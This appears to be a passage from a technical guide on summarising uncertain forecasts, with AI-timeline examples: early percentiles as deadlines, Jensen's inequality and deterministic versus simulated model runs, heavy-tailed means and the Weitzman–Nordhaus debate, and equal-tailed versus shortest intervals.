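For preparations that need a deadline, the median is usually too late. An AI company that finishes a safeguard two years before it is needed has spent some money too soon, but one that finishes two years after has operated dangerous systems without it. By the quantile rule, the company should aim for the 25th percentile if a year of being unprepared is three times as bad as a year of being ready too early, and for the 10th if it is nine times as bad. In the broad forecast, interpolating from the start of 2027, these percentiles fall in mid-2029 and at the start of 2028, compared with a median of 2034.

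Forecasts can also disagree less at early percentiles than at the median. The three August forecasts for the Automated Coder had medians spanning 26 months and 90th percentiles spanning more than 40 years, but their 10th percentiles all fell between January and June 2027. Someone who needed a cautious deadline could have used any of these 10th percentiles.

Using an earlier percentile doesn't resolve the disagreement between every pair of forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2039 as their conditional 25th percentile for AGI. That is more than ten years after Kokotajlo's August median for TED-AI, November 2028, even though TED-AI is in some ways a higher bar. A planner still has to decide which of the two sources to believe.

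A 10th percentile can also be too close to serve as a deadline. In August, January 2027 was five months away, and few institutions can build much in that time. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is inadequate if it assumes the crucial events can't happen in 2027 or has no fallback in case they happen later. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if companies build it in 2027. He concludes that people need more time. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

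Whether a forecast should allow for such a pause depends on who is using it. A government deciding whether to slow AI development needs to know what will happen if it does nothing, so the AI Futures Project's condition suits it. A company setting a date for its own safeguards can't assume that governments will do nothing, so it should include the chance of a slowdown. That would make the median later but might hardly change the 10th percentile, because a pause that nobody has yet agreed to can't do much to delay the earliest arrivals.

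## Simulating the model or running it once at central inputs

The May 2028 date for the Automated Coder came from a single calculation that used Kokotajlo's median estimate for each of three inputs. In a run at central inputs, or deterministic run, the modeller fixes every input at its mean or median and runs the model once. This method is quick and easy to follow. For most models, the result is neither the mean nor the median of the forecast, although readers often take it for one of them.

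### Jensen's inequality

A function is convex if its graph curves upwards, like that of x². For any convex function g and any uncertain input X, Jensen's inequality holds:

E(g(X)) ≥ g(E(X))

For a convex function, the average output is at least as high as the output at the average input. For a concave function, whose graph curves downwards, the average output is at most as high as the output at the average input. The two are equal if the input is certain or the function is a straight line over the input's range.

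Wilson (2021), in *Reporting Deterministic versus Probabilistic Results*, gives an example. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the model is y = x². The mean of x is 3, so running the model once at the mean input gives 9. But the five possible outputs are 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25, and their mean is 11. The mean output is higher because raising x from 3 to 5 adds 16 to the output, while lowering it from 3 to 1 subtracts only 8.

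For a smooth function g, the gap is roughly half the second derivative of g times the variance of the input. In this example the second derivative and the variance are both 2, so the gap is 2. Doubling the input's standard deviation would roughly quadruple the gap, so a central run can be nearly right when the input is well measured but far off when it is poorly known.

### A project with two stages

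Suppose a project has two stages, one after the other. Each needs 12 units of work and runs at 1, 3 or 8 units a year, with equal probability and independently of the other stage. A stage therefore takes 12, 4 or 1.5 years. The table gives the total time in years for the nine equally likely combinations.

| | Second stage slow | Second stage medium | Second stage fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage slow | 24 | 16 | 13.5 |
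| First stage medium | 16 | 8 | 5.5 |
| First stage fast | 13.5 | 5.5 | 3 |

The mean speed is 4 units a year, so a run at mean speeds gives 3 years per stage and 6 years in total. The median speed is 3 units a year, so a run at median speeds gives 4 years per stage and 8 in total. But the mean of the nine totals is 11.7 years and their median is 13.5. The project has a one-in-three chance of finishing within 6 years.

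Running the model once at mean speeds gives too short a time because time is work divided by speed, which makes it a convex function of speed. A stage takes 3 years at the mean speed, but a slow stage takes 9 years longer and a fast one only 1.5 years less.

The result of a single run also depends on how the analyst expresses the input. If she used the years needed per unit of work (1, 1/3 or 1/8) instead of the units done per year, the mean input would be 0.486 and the run would give the correct total of 11.7 years. The total is a linear function of years per unit, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality. AI forecasters have the same choice when they describe a trend by its doubling time or by its number of doublings a year. A run at the mean doubling time will not match a run at the mean number of doublings a year.

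### Why medians survive one step but not a sum

For a single stage, running the model once at the median speed gives the correct median time. A stage takes less than 4 years exactly when its speed is above its median of 3, so the median time is 12/3 = 4 years. The same is true of any monotone transformation, one that always rises or always falls as its input rises, because it preserves or reverses the order of the outcomes. Other quantiles carry over too, but a falling function reverses their order, so the 90th percentile of speed gives the 10th percentile of time.

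With two stages, there is no single order to preserve, because a slow first stage (12 years) can come with a fast second one (1.5 years). The total is then 13.5 years, well above the 8 years we get by adding the medians. If both stages always ran at the same speed, the only possible totals would be 24, 8 and 3 years, and the median would be 8. Adding medians gives the median total when the parts rise and fall together perfectly, but it may not when they are independent.

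More stages make the problem worse. With five stages, a run at median speeds gives 20 years, but the median total is 28.5 years and the mean is 29.2. The chance of finishing within 20 years is 15%. The central run has no slow stages, whereas 87% of five-stage projects have at least one, which is enough to delay the project badly.

A central run can also be too pessimistic. Suppose the two stages are instead alternative routes to the same goal, and the project finishes as soon as either succeeds. At median speeds both take 4 years, so the run gives 4 years. In five of the nine combinations at least one route is fast, so the true median is 1.5 years. A forecast of when the first of several companies will reach a milestone has this structure.

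The fraud-loss model avoids both problems. It multiplies four independent lognormal factors, and the median of such a product is the product of the medians, so a run at the medians gives the correct median of $10 million. Each factor's mean is 32% above its median, and a run at the means gives the correct mean of $30.8 million. A run at the medians no longer gives the correct median when losses are added together. If a second firm had an independent loss with the same distribution, the median of the combined loss would be about $30 million, although the two medians add up to $20 million. The mean of the combined loss would still be the sum of the two means, $61.6 million.

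### Simulation in health economics

Many of the models that health economists use to estimate mean costs and health effects are non-linear. Wilson's main example is a Markov model, which moves patients between health states once a year with fixed probabilities. Patients start in remission, and each year some progress to a worse state or die. A new drug, taken alongside current care, reduces the risk of progression by 30%.

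Wilson ran the model over ten years, first with every input at its mean and then in simulations that drew the uncertain probabilities and the drug's effect from distributions.

| Result for the new drug compared with current care | Run at mean inputs | Mean of 1 million simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost per patient | £4,229 | £4,257 |
| Extra QALYs per patient | 0.214 | 0.203 |
| Cost per QALY gained | £19,807 | £20,970 |

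The error is about 6%, nearly all of it from the QALYs. Runs of 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million draws gave results within about £10 of one another, so simulation noise doesn't explain it. Wilson chose inputs that would put the two results on either side of £20,000 per QALY, the threshold he used for NICE. At the £25,000 in NICE's current manual, this drug would pass on either result, but a slightly more expensive one might not.

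The gap arises because survival over several years is the yearly survival probability raised to a power, which makes it a convex function of that probability. After progression, a patient has a 70% chance of surviving each year on average, but this figure is quite uncertain in the model. At exactly 70%, the chance of surviving five more years is 0.7⁵, or 17%. The average chance over Wilson's distribution for the yearly probability is 23%. The simulation therefore raises QALYs under both treatments, but the increase is larger under current care, where more patients progress, so the drug's advantage shrinks.

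Some analysts have argued that this bias is usually small enough to ignore. Wilson replies that manufacturers have a reason to set prices so that the cost per QALY is just below the threshold, where a small error can reverse the decision. In his experience, running a model once at central inputs tends to make the new treatment look better than it is when there are two options. With more options, the bias can be larger and go in either direction. He acknowledges that no systematic review has yet established this.

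He therefore advises analysts never to lead with a deterministic run of a non-linear model, and to put any they have to present in the supplementary material with a caveat. Computing time is rarely a good reason to skip simulation for a model of this size, as 10,000 simulations took him about 5.5 seconds in the programming language R and 36 seconds in Excel.

Wilson found the guidance of the time too vague. NICE's guide then noted only that simulation gives the best estimates of mean costs and outcomes in non-linear models. In its current manual, NICE wants the committee's preferred estimate to come from a probabilistic analysis whenever possible, unless the model is linear. A company that relies on deterministic results has to justify them, and the committee then decides which estimate is more appropriate. In general, scenario analyses should be probabilistic too.

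Several other rules keep companies from avoiding this requirement. Companies must run enough simulations to keep the sampling error small and must base each input's distribution on evidence. They generally can't leave an input out of the simulation just because it is uncertain, and they must account for any known correlation between inputs. Preferring certain software or a certain model structure does not excuse them from representing the uncertainty properly.

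The manual allows exceptions where simulation is impractical. *Probabilistic analysis*, a guide to the code behind one technology appraisal, describes such a case, in which the model was slow to simulate and the assessors had many scenarios to run. They used a deterministic base case and simulated only that base case as a supplement, because they thought it more important to model the whole sequence of treatments than to measure the effect of uncertain inputs. This can be reasonable, since a simpler model that ignored the sequence might have been wrong by much more than the 6% in Wilson's example.

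### Median parameters in AI timeline models

Like the two-stage project, AI timeline models have uncertain speeds and steps that must happen in sequence. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the median arrival date across simulations from the "arrival date with median parameters", which comes from a single run. AI Futures Project warns that the two dates sometimes differ significantly.

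One version of the model that the AI Futures Project published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 predicted when AI would reach "superhuman coder", a somewhat stricter milestone than the Automated Coder. It did this by extrapolating the time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete. With Lifland's median parameters, a single run gave January 2027 if the time horizon grew faster than exponentially and September 2028 if it grew exponentially. The simulated median was originally August 2027, according to the project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

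The simulated median lies between the two single runs. The choice between two kinds of growth has no median, so a single run can use only one of them, while a simulation can give some probability to each. In this case, though, errors in the model mattered more than the choice of summary. Correcting the problems two critics found moved the simulated median 27 months, from August 2027 to November 2029.

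For the replacement model of December 2025, the run at median parameters gave December 2031, and the simulated median was around 2032. One possible reason the gap is so small is that a single input largely determines the date. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the model and finds that one of them alone can move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter determines whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last. If one input dominates and the date moves steadily with it, the model behaves like a single stage, and median inputs give roughly the median date. The central run can then be about right for the median, but it doesn't show the two decades of uncertainty around it.

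The central run was much less informative about what happens after AI automates coding. In the December model, AI may be able to keep accelerating its own progress through better research taste alone, meaning better judgment about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. This depends on how fast new ideas become harder to find and how fast AI's research taste improves. With median parameters these rates are 0.315 and 0.248, so progress from this source slows down, with each doubling of AI's effect on research speed taking 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the one before.

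But in 38% of the simulations successive doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the April model, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Ten doublings take about 26 times as long as the first one if each takes 1.2 times as long as the last, but only 3.2 times as long if the ratio is 0.7. (Growth in computing power and better coding would shorten the total in both cases.) A reader who saw only the central run would conclude that the model predicts no such acceleration, even though it occurs in more than a third of the simulations. A single run has this weakness whenever crossing a threshold changes the kind of result and the inputs could fall on either side.

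The single run also leaves out correlations. The AI Futures Project assumes that if AI's coding ability improves quickly, its research taste probably will too, so simulations that reach a superhuman coder early tend to accelerate faster afterwards. Among those that reach one in 2027, 35% accelerate more sharply than the April model did at its median parameters.

A single run can also differ from a published median for other reasons. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder was six months earlier than the date from the three-input calculation, but the full model lets the doubling time shorten as AI automates more coding tasks. Lifland and colleagues also combined the results of three methods, and Kokotajlo then moved his date one month earlier by judgment. The six-month gap therefore does not measure the error from using central inputs.

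Other models of AI development have also produced both kinds of result. Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which simulates how AI could automate the economy and its own development, originally predicted AGI in 2040 with the settings he chose. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page for the same model, reports simulations with parameters drawn from distributions that represent his beliefs. They give an 89% chance of full economic automation before 2100, which leaves an 11% chance that it doesn't happen by then. A single run can't show that 11% chance, because it either reaches the milestone or doesn't. GATE, a similar model from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives 2034 for AGI with its median parameters. That date comes from one run and isn't necessarily the median of GATE's forecast.

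### What a single run is good for

A single run is often the best way to see how a model works, because each quantity follows one path and a reader can trace a change in the result to its cause. The AI Futures Project used median parameters "for ease of reasoning" when it explained why its superhuman coder date had moved from January 2027 to December 2031. It attributed about two years of the delay to a smaller speed-up from AI before the milestone, and about one year each to slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for computing power to run experiments, and new parameter estimates. This kind of explanation would be much harder when comparing two simulated medians, because the middle run in one model might have little in common with the middle run in the other.

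A single run also works well for interactive displays. On the project's website, a visitor can adjust a parameter and see how one trajectory changes. The display needs a clear label, because several newspapers mistook the default trajectory for Kokotajlo's forecast.

Single runs can also help to find the inputs that matter most. NICE accepts them for this purpose, but considers them less suitable for making the decision if the model is non-linear. Wilson suggests a better method for inputs with non-linear effects. The analyst fixes the input of interest at one value, simulates all the others, records the mean results and repeats this for the next value. Each repeat can reuse the same draws, with only the column for that input replaced. In Wilson's Markov model, the drug must cut the risk of progression by at least 29.5% to be worth £20,000 per QALY when estimated from central runs, and by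 about 32% when estimated from simulations.

When the input distributions are mostly guesses, it is better to simulate the model with several plausible sets of ranges and show how much the result changes than to lead with a central run. A modeller might still prefer the central run because a simulated mean can depend heavily on guessed extremes. But the central run also involves a guess, since it assumes that every input is known exactly, which is usually the least believable distribution available.

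A report that includes a central run can also show where the result falls in the simulated distribution. For the two-stage project, running the model at mean speeds gives 6 years, and two thirds of the simulated projects take longer.

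## Checking how much of a mean comes from the tail

A simulated mean can depend heavily on extreme outcomes that the modeller had to guess. The analyst can check this by calculating how much of the mean comes from the highest outcomes, then changing the shape of the distribution there and seeing how far the mean moves.

### The share from the top outcomes

To find the share of a simulated mean that comes from the top 1% of draws, the analyst divides the sum of those draws by the sum of all the draws. For a lognormal distribution, the share of the mean that comes from outcomes above a given quantile is exactly Φ(s − z), where s is the log-scale standard deviation, z is the standard normal quantile at the same level, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

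For the fraud loss, s is 1.5 and z is 2.326 at the 99th percentile, so the top 1% of outcomes supplies Φ(−0.826), or about 20%, of the mean. The top 5% supplies about 44%. The top 1%'s share grows quickly with the spread, from 3% at s = 0.5 to 37% at s = 2.

About a fifth of the firm's $30.8 million mean comes from the top 1% of fraud losses, which start at $328 million. The firm has probably never had a loss that large, so it got that part of the mean by assuming that the lognormal shape continues upwards.

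### Replacing the top 1%

Another shape could fit the ordinary losses just as well. Suppose the firm keeps everything below $328 million and gives the top 1% a Pareto tail, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x:

P(X > x) = 0.01 × (328/x)^α, for x of at least 328

The tail exponent α determines how heavy the tail is. Doubling the loss divides the chance of exceeding it by four if α is 2 and by two if α is 1. If α is above 1, the average loss within the tail is 328 × α/(α − 1) million dollars. Losses below $328 million contribute $24.5 million to the mean, so the mean is 24.5 + 3.28 × α/(α − 1) million dollars.

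| Shape of the top 1% | 99.9th percentile ($ million) | Mean ($ million) | Share of the mean from the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1,030 | 30.8 | 20% |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 1,040 | 31.1 | 21% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 1,520 | 34.3 | 29% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 2,660 | 60.6 | 60% |
| Pareto, exponent 1 or less | 3,280 or more | Infinite | – |

The median is $10 million and the 90th percentile is $68.4 million in every row. The mean hardly changes with an exponent of 2, but it doubles with an exponent of 1.1. The 20% share in the first row does not reflect this sensitivity because it was calculated from the lognormal tail. An analyst who finds a small tail share should still try a heavier tail.

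Simulation can also hide how much of the mean comes from the tail. With a tail exponent of 1.1, the largest outcomes, which together have a one-in-10,000 chance of occurring, supply 39% of the mean. A simulation of 10,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

### Why past data seldom settle the question

Suppose the firm pools its records with other firms' to get 1,000 firm-years of independent data. About ten losses in that data should exceed $328 million. The usual estimate of α from k such losses has a standard error of roughly α/√k, so an estimate of 1.5 from ten losses has a 95% range of about 0.6 to 2.4. That range covers every Pareto row in the table. With 10,000 firm-years, the range would narrow to between 1.2 and 1.8, which still allows a mean from $32 million to $44 million. Few firms could use that much history, since fraud committed with today's AI may not resemble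 fraud from ten years ago.

This calculation assumes that the tail is Pareto and doesn't test whether it is lognormal instead. A lognormal density eventually falls faster than any Pareto density, but *Gibrat's law for cities* (2009) notes that it looks like a Pareto density whose exponent rises slowly. For the fraud loss, the slope of the lognormal density matches a Pareto exponent of about 1.6 at $328 million and 2.6 at $3.28 billion. According to the paper, a powerful test should separate the two shapes if the tail data span a factor of 100 to 1,000. The firm would therefore need records of losses up to at least $33 billion.

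One common but weaker check plots the average amount by which losses exceed a threshold, for increasing thresholds. The plot is a rising straight line for a Pareto distribution, but it also rises for a lognormal one and bends only slightly. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) found that analysts need more than 10,000 observations on average to tell the two plots apart.

Records of real disasters are short. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) compared how well a lognormal and a power law (the Pareto shape) fit the death tolls of historical epidemics. For the 21 largest, each with more than 350,000 deaths, the lognormal did not fit significantly better than the power law. Over the full range of epidemics it did, so a forecaster could cite the same records in support of either tail.

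### The Bahadur–Savage result

More data would help with these problems if the analyst knew what family of shapes to consider, but without that knowledge no finite amount is enough. Bahadur and Savage (1956) proved this in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems* for any class of distributions with finite means that includes every possible mean and every mixture of its members. Suppose a method gives a confidence interval that contains the true mean at least 95% of the time for every distribution in the class. Then the interval must also contain any other given number at least 95% of the time, which makes it useless.

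*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof that adds a rare, huge outcome. Mixing a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $3.08 trillion into the fraud loss distribution, which has a mean of $30.8 million, doubles the mean to $61.6 million. But a sample of 1,000 losses has a 99% chance of missing the new outcome, and such a sample looks exactly like one from the original distribution. A method whose range contains the mean 95% of the time for the new distribution must therefore include $61.6 million at least 94% of the time for the old one. Making the extra loss rarer and larger brings that 94% as close to 95% as you like.

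A non-negative quantity has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its mean, so a single randomly sampled loss of $800 million shows with 95% confidence that the mean loss is above $40 million. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that assume nothing about the data's shape except that values can't be negative. There is no matching upper limit on the mean, as Chen (2023) explains in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*.

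Unlike the mean, the median has a standard method that gives valid confidence intervals whatever the distribution (Medarametla and Candès, 2021, *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference*). Each observation has an even chance of falling on either side of the median, so with 100 independent observations the median lies between the 40th and the 61st smallest about 96% of the time. High quantiles need more data. A 95% upper confidence limit on the 99th percentile requires at least 299 observations.

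A known upper bound on losses makes inference about the mean possible again, though it can require many observations. If no loss can exceed B, a formula in Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates gives a 95% interval of the sample average plus or minus B × √(ln 40/(2n)), where n is the number of observations. With a bound of $1 billion and 1,000 observations, the margin is $43 million, which is more than the mean. Reducing it to $5 million would take about 74,000 observations.

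### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of ignorance can overwhelm a cost-benefit analysis. His model compares consumption today with consumption about two centuries from now, after climate damage. Let C be future consumption as a multiple of today's, and let Y be its logarithm. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to a poorer society, in proportion to exp(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. The amount society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future is

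β × E(exp(−ηY))

where β is a discount for time. If Y follows a bell curve with known mean μ and standard deviation s, this equals β × exp(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite.

But nobody knows s, so society has to estimate it from a finite number of past observations. If society starts with no strong view, its predictive distribution for Y is a Student t distribution, which looks much like a bell curve in the middle but has tails that fall only as a power of the distance from the centre. As outcomes get worse, exp(−ηY) grows exponentially, faster than the probabilities shrink, so its expected value is infinite however many observations there are.

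Weitzman then set a minimum level of consumption, based on how much society would pay to reduce the risk of its own destruction. This minimum makes the answer finite. His "dismal theorem" is that, for any finite amount of data, the answer grows without limit as this willingness to pay rises. In one example, society values a small reduction in the risk at 1,000 times annual consumption per unit of probability, and the risk of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5%. With η = 2, society should pay up to 83% of its consumption to remove the risk. If the multiple were 100, roughly what studies of individual lives suggest, the same formula would give 33%, and nobody could determine from data which multiple is right for a civilisation.

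Weitzman (2011) gave a simpler illustration in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, using climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He fitted a Pareto distribution and a bell curve to the same two figures, a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of more than 10°C was 1.4% under the Pareto distribution, 20,000 times the 7 in 10 million under the bell curve.

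### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, disputed two of the theorem's assumptions in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). One is that the harm from lost consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus considered this unrealistic, because a society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid no matter how small the chance of a collision. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of disaster when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

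The theorem also needs a heavy enough tail. Weitzman got one by assuming that society learns about the key parameter only from samples. Nordhaus replied that scientists can also use what they know about physics. He regressed temperature on carbon dioxide using 400,000 years of ice-core data and got a climate sensitivity of about 11°C. This can serve as an upper bound because warming also releases carbon dioxide, so a simple regression overstates the effect of the gas. He suggested cutting the distribution off at around 12°C.

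To estimate the tail of consumption, Nordhaus looked at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. His estimated tail exponents ranged from about 2.3 to 4.5, depending on the sample. He concluded that the theorem would apply only if people were more averse to risk than economists normally observe. The evidence is thinnest for the largest falls, which matter most, because the far end of his curve comes entirely from Liberia and a recession in one country is not a close guide to a global catastrophe.

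Weitzman replied in 2011 that the infinity is a side issue. Bounding temperature, utility or probability makes the result finite, but its size then depends on details of the bound that nobody can justify. A limit on temperature also doesn't limit the damage. The standard damage formula put the loss from 10°C of warming at only 19% of world output, and Weitzman saw no good reason to trust the formula so far outside the temperatures it was built for.

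Nordhaus proposed a check that doesn't depend on who is right about the climate. The analyst repeats the calculation with rarer and rarer events included and sees whether the answer stops changing. His example was setting a building code for the 100-year earthquake, then the 1,000-year one, and so on. If the required distance from the fault stops changing, the analyst can ignore the rest of the tail. For the fraud loss, the check gives these means in millions of dollars.

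| Shape of the top 1% | Ignoring the worst 1 in 100 | Worst 1 in 1,000 | Worst 1 in 10,000 | Worst 1 in 100,000 | Ignoring nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 24.5 | 29.1 | 30.4 | 30.7 | 30.8 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 24.5 | 29.8 | 32.2 | 33.4 | 34.3 |
| Pareto, exponent 1.1 | 24.5 | 31.3 | 36.8 | 41.3 | 60.6 |
| Pareto, exponent 1 | 24.5 | 32.1 | 39.6 | 47.2 | Infinite |

Nordhaus argues persuasively that an infinite expected loss requires special assumptions, and that finding one would not by itself identify the best policy. For example, if nothing can stop the very largest asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much to spend on deflecting the others. But the last two rows support Weitzman's weaker claim that a finite mean can be almost as hard to estimate as an infinite one, and nobody could use data to tell those two rows apart.

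### AI forecasts that depend on the tail

The upper limit on one input to Tadepalli's model of accelerating AI research is a tail choice of this kind. The model calculates a multiplier by dividing by one minus that input, which is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.83. If the input could go up to 1, the multiplier would have a Pareto tail with an exponent of 1.

| Upper limit of the input | Median multiplier | Mean multiplier |
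|---|---|---|
| 0.83 (Tadepalli's choice) | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 4.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | Infinite |

If the input is independent of the others, the mean of the capability returns rises in proportion to the mean multiplier. Raising the limit from 0.83 to 0.99 would more than double the mean return, while the median multiplier would rise by only 16%. The mean from this simulation would therefore depend mostly on the choice of limit, but Tadepalli leads with medians and the share of draws above one, which are much less sensitive to it.

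The mean of a damage model can be just as sensitive to the tail. Suppose the ransomware forecast by Murray and colleagues is lognormal with a log-scale standard deviation of 1.35, about the lowest that fits its skew. Replacing the top 1% with a Pareto tail would leave every percentile up to the 99th unchanged, but it would raise the mean by 11% if the tail's exponent were 1.5 and by 86% if it were 1.1.

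In models of existential risk, the size of the tail often depends on how much of the future is counted. Rethink Priorities counted only the next 120 to 180 years when it estimated that Scenario 1 would avert 13 DALYs per $1,000, compared with 19 for bed nets. If the catastrophe were permanent and later centuries counted as much as this one, a horizon ten times as long would raise the mean for Scenario 1 to roughly 130 and reverse the ranking, but the median would still be zero.

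### What to report when the mean depends on the tail

The simplest remedy is a cap, if there is a real one. Suppose the firm has $1 billion in assets and can't lose more than that. It can then count every larger loss as $1 billion, and all the tails in the first table, down to an exponent of 1, give a mean between $30.0 million and $31.4 million. The choice of tail no longer matters. (The firm should set the extreme draws to $1 billion and not delete them, because deleting them treats the disasters as impossible.)

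But a cap often limits only one party's share of the loss. If fraud costs more than the firm owns, its customers and creditors bear the rest, so a regulator adding up the total harm can't use the firm's cap. A looser cap also narrows the range of possible means less. With a cap of $10 billion, the means range from $30.8 million to $39.0 million. An analyst who isn't sure of a bound should try one ten times higher, and if the mean changes much, the report should give the bound alongside the mean.

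If no bound is convincing, the report can show the mean under several assumptions about the tail. Weitzman recommended this for climate policy, including several formulas for extreme damage. This shows how little the data constrain the tail, but it gives the reader a range, which the forecaster can influence by choosing which tails to include. Averaging these means doesn't solve the problem, because the heaviest tail dominates the average. If the firm gives even a 1% weight to a tail with an exponent of 1, its overall mean is infinite.

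Reporting the tail separately is often clearer. The firm could say that losses average $24.8 million in the 99% of years without an extreme loss, and that the worst 1% adds between $6 million and $36 million to the overall mean, depending on whether the tail is lognormal or Pareto with an exponent of 1.1. Readers can then see which part the evidence supports. The dividing line is arbitrary, though, and people may repeat the $24.8 million as if it were the full expected loss. It is also hard to hold forecasters accountable for the tail figure, because the average of the worst 1% of outcomes is not elicitable by itself.

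The firm could lead with the median and the 90th percentile, which are the same under every tail because they don't depend on the size of the worst losses. But suppose an insurer offers to cover the part of each year's losses above $328 million. The policy wouldn't change the firm's median or 90th percentile, so neither would show any benefit from it. Its expected payments are $3.0 million a year if the tail is lognormal and $33 million if the tail is Pareto with an exponent of 1.1. The firm can't decide what to pay for the policy without making an assumption about the tail.

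## Equal-tailed and shortest intervals for skewed forecasts

The interval between the firm's 10th and 90th percentiles, $1.5 million to $68.4 million, has an 80% chance of containing the loss, and its ends don't depend on the shape of the extreme tail. Other 80% intervals are possible, since one can start at any quantile up to the 20th percentile if it ends 80 percentage points higher. A reader who sees only "80% interval" can't tell which one the forecaster chose, and for the fraud loss the choice can halve the upper end.

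### Three ways to choose an interval

An equal-tailed interval leaves out the same probability on each side, so an 80% interval runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The shortest interval is the narrowest that holds the stated probability. For a modal interval, the forecaster fixes the width and finds the position with the most probability.

Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018), in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*, show that the density has the same height at both ends of the shortest interval. If it were higher at the lower end, the forecaster could shift the interval down slightly, gain more probability at the bottom than she lost at the top, and then shorten the interval until it had its original coverage again.

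For a lognormal forecast with median m and log-scale standard deviation s, the shortest 80% interval runs from m·exp(−s² − s·d) to m·exp(−s² + s·d), where d satisfies Φ(d − s) − Φ(−d − s) = 0.8. When s = 1.5, d is about 2.34.

| 80% interval for the fraud loss | Equal-tailed | Shortest |
|---|---|---|
| Range ($ million) | 1.5 to 68.4 | 0.03 to 35.4 |
| Width ($ million) | 66.9 | 35.3 |
| Chance of a loss below it | 10% | 0.006% |
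| Chance of a loss above it | 10% | 20% |
| Share of the mean from losses above it | 59% | 74% |

The shortest interval puts almost all of the excluded 20% in the upper tail, so in effect it is a one-sided statement that the loss has an 80% chance of being below $35.4 million. A manager who mistook that figure for the 90th percentile would set aside about half the reserve the firm needs.

A modal interval $20 million wide would run from just above zero to just above $20 million and hold 68% of the probability. Modal intervals suit decisions where a constraint outside the forecast fixes the width. For example, an agency that can keep an emergency team on standby for only three years wants the three-year period most likely to contain the milestone. In the broad timeline forecast with a median of 2034, that period is 2027 to 2029, which has a 30% chance of containing it.

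To find the shortest 80% interval from 10,000 sorted simulation draws, OIML compares the 1st draw with the 8,001st, the 2nd with the 8,002nd and so on, and keeps the closest pair. For the fraud loss, the lower end will be one of the few smallest draws, so its exact value depends mostly on chance. Picking the narrowest of many candidates makes the interval slightly too narrow, though the effect is tiny with enough draws. In OIML's test with 100,000 draws from a uniform distribution, intervals meant to contain 95% contained 94.92% on average.

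OIML suggests saying which kind of interval a report gives. The choice hardly matters when the skew is mild. In OIML's example, the equal-tailed 95% interval is 1.76 units long and the shortest is 1.69. For a forecast as skewed as the fraud loss, the label is essential, and software can change the kind of interval without the analyst noticing. According to a note in mmm-framework's *Source code for mmm_framework.utils.arviz_compat*, newer versions of ArviZ, a Python package for Bayesian analysis, changed the default summary interval from a highest-density interval to an 89% equal-tailed one.

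### Why the shortest interval depends on the scale

The logarithm of the firm's loss has a symmetric, bell-shaped density, so its shortest 80% interval is the equal-tailed one. Converted back to dollars, that interval runs from $1.5 million to $68.4 million. The interval that was shortest in dollars is much longer on the log scale, because its upper end is about 1,100 times its lower end, compared with 47 times for the equal-tailed interval.

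The equal-tailed interval is the same on both scales because its ends are quantiles. Densities don't carry over, because a change of scale stretches some parts of the range more than others. *Frequentist and Bayesian Confidence Intervals* describes the same problem in physics, where equal-density limits for a mass can differ from those calculated from the mass squared. Linear changes, such as converting dollars to pounds or waiting times to calendar dates, don't cause this problem.

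Many models used to forecast AI work in logarithms, so it is easy to report a shortest interval on one scale and have readers interpret it on another. For example, a forecast of the computing operations needed for a milestone might have a median of 10^28 and a standard deviation of one power of ten. On the log scale, the shortest 80% interval runs from about 10^26.7 to 10^29.3. In plain operations, it runs from about 10^22.6 to 10^28.8, reaching more than five powers of ten below the median because all the small values together take up almost no width on that scale.

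The shortest interval for a waiting time also depends on the scale used. If the wait for a milestone is lognormal with a median of five years and s = 1, the shortest 80% interval is 1.4 to 18 years for a modeller who works in log years, but 0.3 to 11.7 years for one who works in years. The two modellers hold identical beliefs, yet one appears to expect the milestone much sooner. Their intervals would have matched if both had reported the 10th and 90th percentiles.

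### The case for the shortest interval

The shortest interval is attractive because, for a single-peaked forecast, every value inside it has at least as high a density as any value outside. The equal-tailed interval lacks this property. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes lowering a horizontal line from the peak of the density until the values where the curve is above the line together have the required probability.

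Equal-tailed intervals can fail this test badly. The equal-tailed interval for the fraud loss excludes the mode, $1.1 million, but includes $68 million, where the density is 48 times lower. *Equal-Tailed Interval (ETI)*, a manual page for the statistics package bayestestR, calls this property undesirable in a summary of the credible values.

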